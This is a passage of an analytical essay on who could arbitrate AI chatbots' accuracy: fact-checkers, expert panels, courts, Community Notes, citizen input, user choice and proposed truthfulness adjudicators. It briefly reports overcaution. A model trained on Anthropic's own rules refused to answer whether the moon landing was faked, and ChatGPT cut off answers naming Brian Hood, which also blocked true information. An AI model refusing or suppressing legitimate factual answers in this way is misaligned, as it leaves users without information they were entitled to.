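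The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model with the right summary only had to copy the answer. This shows that models can use an existing fact-check, but not that they can check a claim nobody has checked before.

The low scores also overstate how far the models were from PolitiFact's ratings, because a model that answers "Mostly True" when PolitiFact chose "Half True" gets no more credit than one that answers "Pants on Fire". An earlier study that reduced the ratings to true and false found that the much older GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time. The models DeVerna and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

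Political scientists disagree about whether such ratings can be objective. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers treat political claims as plainly true or false, although many are predictions or claims about causes. They also objected to how fact-checkers choose statements and how they split or combine them. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that fact-checking organisations mostly reached the same verdict when they checked the same campaign advertisements.

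Her reply is reassuring about simple claims, such as how a senator voted, but less so about causes and predictions, where fact-checkers who read the same sources could easily share a mistake. It also doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a fact-checker could rate every statement correctly and still make one party look more dishonest by checking it more often. Selection matters less for a chatbot, since its users choose the questions, but it matters a lot for an evaluator who builds an answer key from fact-checkers' archives.

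Fact-checkers publish their evidence, which makes their errors easier to find than a company's. But they can depend on platforms for money, which weakens their independence. Meta paid fact-checkers in the US until 2025, when it replaced them with notes written by users.

Governments have also started to call their own work fact-checking. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes War on Fakes, a Russian state-backed project that endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. Fact-checkers linked to Iran's government found AI-altered protest images and presented them as evidence that the protests were staged. The images were altered, but that doesn't show that nobody protested.

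Independent fact-checkers have an international network with shared standards, and Russia now sponsors a rival called the Global Fact-Checking Network. A developer therefore can't just tell a chatbot to trust fact-checkers. Someone has to check who funds each one and whether it ever rules against its sponsor.

### Expert panels

Experts can also set the standard for grading chatbots. Forum AI, an evaluation company, asked former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both US parties to define a good answer to questions about the news. It then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade 12,542 answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's.

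Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a single citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share of election answers with a factual error at nearly 36%, which is still high. The AI judges disagreed with the experts more often than they found errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between ChatGPT and Grok.

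Grok came first in another expert study. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight free chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics from 15 countries. The topics included India's caste system and Romania's hospitals. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic. A separate group scored the chatbots' descriptions from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Grok averaged 4.59, Gemini 4.35, ChatGPT 4.10 and Meta AI 3.63.

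The two results are compatible. Forum AI looked for any false detail in answers about recent news, while Dragomir and colleagues asked chatbots for brief overviews and averaged accuracy with qualities such as tone. A description of Romania's health system could score well without mentioning the hospital fires and corruption cases that Romanians argue about. The chatbots had also changed between the studies. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently.

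Chatbots' accuracy also depends on how a question is asked. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions written from same-day BBC reports. The best got over 90% right when the questions were multiple-choice, but lost 11–13% when they had to answer freely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* adds that the chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, as many real questions do.

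Experts are probably the most competent judges of whether an answer about Romanian hospitals is accurate and whether it leaves out anything important. They are too slow and expensive to grade millions of answers, so Forum AI trained AI judges to imitate them. Whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence over the result. A former cabinet official knows a great deal about government but may have a record to defend, and including people from both parties doesn't correct for a mistake that both parties made.

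### Courts

A court hears both sides, applies rules of evidence and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Judges are usually better insulated from outside pressure than fact-checkers, and they can make a company hand over documents. But a court acts only when somebody with a legal claim sues, and the person with a claim over a false statement is usually the one it was about.

James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google wrote that he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although he says the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. A judge let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, sixteen months later, and Keene alleges that false statements were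 still appearing that month. The court has not yet decided whether his allegations are true.

In the US, well-known people must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule suits a newspaper, where an editor approved the article, but nobody at an AI company reads most answers before users do. The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over statements its AI made about him, and Google failed to get the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory of malice, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminates Google. That seems like weak evidence, because the chatbot could have made up that output too.

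A court can rule for an AI company even when its system's answer was false. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a made-up claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Courts elsewhere may be stricter. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting a German ruling that held it liable for false claims in AI Overviews.

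European data protection law offers another way to challenge false statements, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as the murderer of two of his children. An accuracy complaint under this law doesn't require proof that the false statement damaged anyone's reputation.

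All these cases concern claims about particular people. A chatbot defames nobody by saying that vaccines cause autism or giving the wrong voting deadline. Lawsuits can also lead companies to suppress true statements along with false ones. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely called him a convicted criminal. Blocking his name prevented the libel but also kept users from learning that he had exposed a bribery scandal.

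### Crowds

On X's Community Notes, volunteers propose short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers decide which notes the public sees. The system selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because a simple majority vote would let a large political camp approve whatever it liked.

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which in simplified notation is:

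predicted rating = *b* + *h* + (*v* × *n*)

Here *b* is the rating this rater typically gives, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *n* is the note's viewpoint, and *h* is how helpful people find the note once the software has allowed for viewpoint. A note appears publicly if *h* is at least 0.40, *n* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some other checks. To avoid relying on a handful of ratings, the software also pulls *h* towards zero, about as strongly as nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness would.

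Suppose that every rater has a *b* of 0.2, and that the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Four notes would then score as follows:

| Note | "Helpful" in camp 1 | "Helpful" in camp 2 | *h* | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0.24 | No |
| C | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.32 | No |
| D | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.42 | Yes |

Notes A and B each have the approval of 30 out of 40 raters, but the software attributes most of B's approval to the raters' viewpoint. All six people who rated note C liked it, and it fails only because six ratings are too few. Laprevotte also criticises an odd side effect of the formula. If six more people, three from each camp, rated note D "somewhat helpful", its score would fall to 0.39, even though that rating is higher than their usual 0.2.

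The notes that pass tend to be good. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. But only 9% of proposed notes appear, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could block the notes it targets.

AI now writes many Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached the public in June 2026. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs the system. Among posts with a public note, 42% had only AI-written notes, so the AI covered many posts that human writers had not. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of public notes by 86% since September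 2025.

Researchers outside the company also found that raters like AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had their own AI system write 1,614 notes and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all marked the AI notes as helpful more often than the human ones. But only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. The most likely reason is that X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and collected fewer ratings.

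Human raters still make the final decision, but SpaceXAI's AI heavily influences what they vote on. It chooses posts, drafts notes and deletes the notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The company also trained it on what raters liked before, which should make its notes more acceptable to them but not necessarily more accurate.

Community Notes has a better claim to legitimacy than a panel picked by a company, since many people can join and the data and scoring code are public. But like Stray's surveys, it tests what opposing camps will accept, so an accurate note about the 2020 election may never be published. Readers can therefore treat a public note as decent evidence that a post is misleading, but they can infer very little about a post's accuracy from the lack of one.

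### Citizens

Citizens can help write the rules instead of grading answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

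The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they thought they couldn't carry out through training, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's rules would contain as many separate ideas as the 95 in Anthropic's own.

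They then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each set of rules. About half the ideas overlapped, but the public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and was about equally good at maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer. It also declined more often to give political opinions.

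OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. They ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts, without reading the company's rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of them and rejected or postponed changes based on others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

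*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's exercise is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support partly answers this objection, because neither group can pass a statement that the other rejects. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each group, a statement can pass easily even if everyone in that minority votes against it.

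What people are allowed to decide also matters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who takes part, at which stage and with how much influence, and that public input should extend to a system's objectives and design. In both exercises, the company set the participants' task and decided what to do with the results.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) doubts that a company can gain authority through its own procedures, however fair. He wants rules made in institutions that people already recognise, explained in terms they understand, and open to challenge before an impartial reviewer. By "legitimacy" he means people's belief that power is rightful, and that belief can be mistaken. His requirements are still a good guide to what the companies' exercises lack, especially an impartial reviewer.

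The main objection to asking citizens is that a vote can't make a factual claim true. Whether vaccines cause autism, for example, doesn't depend on what people think. A vote can at most provide evidence. If 1,001 people judge a yes-or-no question separately and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, it will be wrong just as often. People also don't judge separately, because they read the same news and talk to each other.

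Defenders can accept all this and reply that citizens should decide how a chatbot handles open questions, such as whether it gives an opinion on abortion when asked and how much space it gives to a view that few people hold. Citizens could also judge how much worse it is to state a wrong answer as settled than to treat a correct answer as open. Experts can estimate the chance of each mistake, but they have no special authority over how much it matters.

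The moon-landing answer shows how this can work. People voted for objectivity, not on whether astronauts reached the moon, and the model applied that rule to the evidence. But if citizens also voted on which questions are open, a majority could reopen a factual question it disliked.

### Letting users choose

Perhaps no one needs to decide for everybody. The argument for letting users choose runs like this:

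1. People disagree about which arbiter to trust.
2. If several systems compete, each person can use one whose judgment they trust.
3. Users will abandon systems that mislead them.
4. So users should choose, and no arbiter should have the last word for everyone.

The third premise is the weakest, because users often can't tell when a system has misled them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) adds that accurate answers also benefit people who didn't choose the system, such as the neighbours of someone deciding whether to get a measles vaccine.

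Choice among systems could also leave people with fewer shared facts. Two voters whose chatbots give different death tolls for the same war will struggle to discuss whether their country should send weapons. Asmolov expects a similar loss of shared facts between countries, as governments build national AI systems that each check facts in their own way. He cites reports that Russian models heavily censor the war in Ukraine, and says Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western chatbots. Such a ban would leave most Russians with little choice of system.

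Asmolov would rather have AI show users how different sides interpret an event than rule on what is true. He insists that this doesn't make all claims equally valid. The approach could help someone understand why Russians and Ukrainians see the war so differently, but it won't establish who shelled a particular hospital. A government with a weak case would gain if chatbots presented that question as a matter of perspective.

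A more limited choice avoids many of the drawbacks. Users could choose a chatbot's tone, its moral outlook or how readily it gives opinions, while all versions used the same evidence on factual questions. OpenAI has suggested that it might offer several defaults that reflect different value systems. Someone would still need to check the facts the versions share.

### Specialised bodies for judging truthfulness

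Evans and colleagues propose institutions to judge disputed claims. Their standard is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They judge a system's statements rather than its beliefs, because a test of belief would reward a system for coming to believe falsehoods that were useful to it.

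Certifiers would test a system before release and check that the company released the same version. Adjudicators would examine individual statements that someone had challenged. Other organisations could test released systems by trying to get them to say false things, then publish the results, much as consumer groups do with products. Forum AI and the researchers who tested chatbots on voting rules already do something like this, though they can't penalise anyone.

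Adjudicators would fill a gap that courts leave, because they could consider a false claim about vaccines without an injured party or proof of harm. Under the negligence standard, they also wouldn't have to settle every hard question, only whether a competent system should have avoided the error. But that depends on what other systems get right, so if all the leading models learned the same error from the same websites, none would seem negligent.

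The greatest danger is that a government, a party or an industry takes control of these bodies and uses them for censorship. Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- AI systems could express almost any view if they added a suitable warning, for example that the adjudicators would probably consider it false.
- Adjudicators would rely on evidence more than on their own earlier rulings, so that a mistake didn't become permanent.
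- Several bodies would share the work, or a decentralised community like Wikipedia's would do it, so that no single group could easily control the outcome.

The first safeguard would have helped with the origin of COVID-19, because a chatbot could have discussed a laboratory leak in early 2021 while telling users that the WHO thought it unlikely. But the safeguard would also let a chatbot promote the claim that vaccines cause autism with a warning attached, and users may stop reading warnings they see often. The safeguard therefore works better for views that users ask about than for views the chatbot brings up itself.

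Relying on evidence instead of precedent makes rulings easier to correct but harder to predict, and a company that can't predict them may make its chatbot hedge on everything. Evans and colleagues argue that having several bodies also has a drawback, because it creates more targets and some group may capture at least one. If companies could choose their own certifier, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient. Evans and colleagues discuss having a government set the required standard and license private regulators to enforce it. That would limit how far regulators could compete on leniency, but the government would then be setting the standard for claims about itself.

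They recommend starting with small experiments in narrow fields. Voting rules would be a sensible first choice because the correct answers are public, mistakes can cause people to lose their vote, and an adjudicator's errors would be easy to catch.
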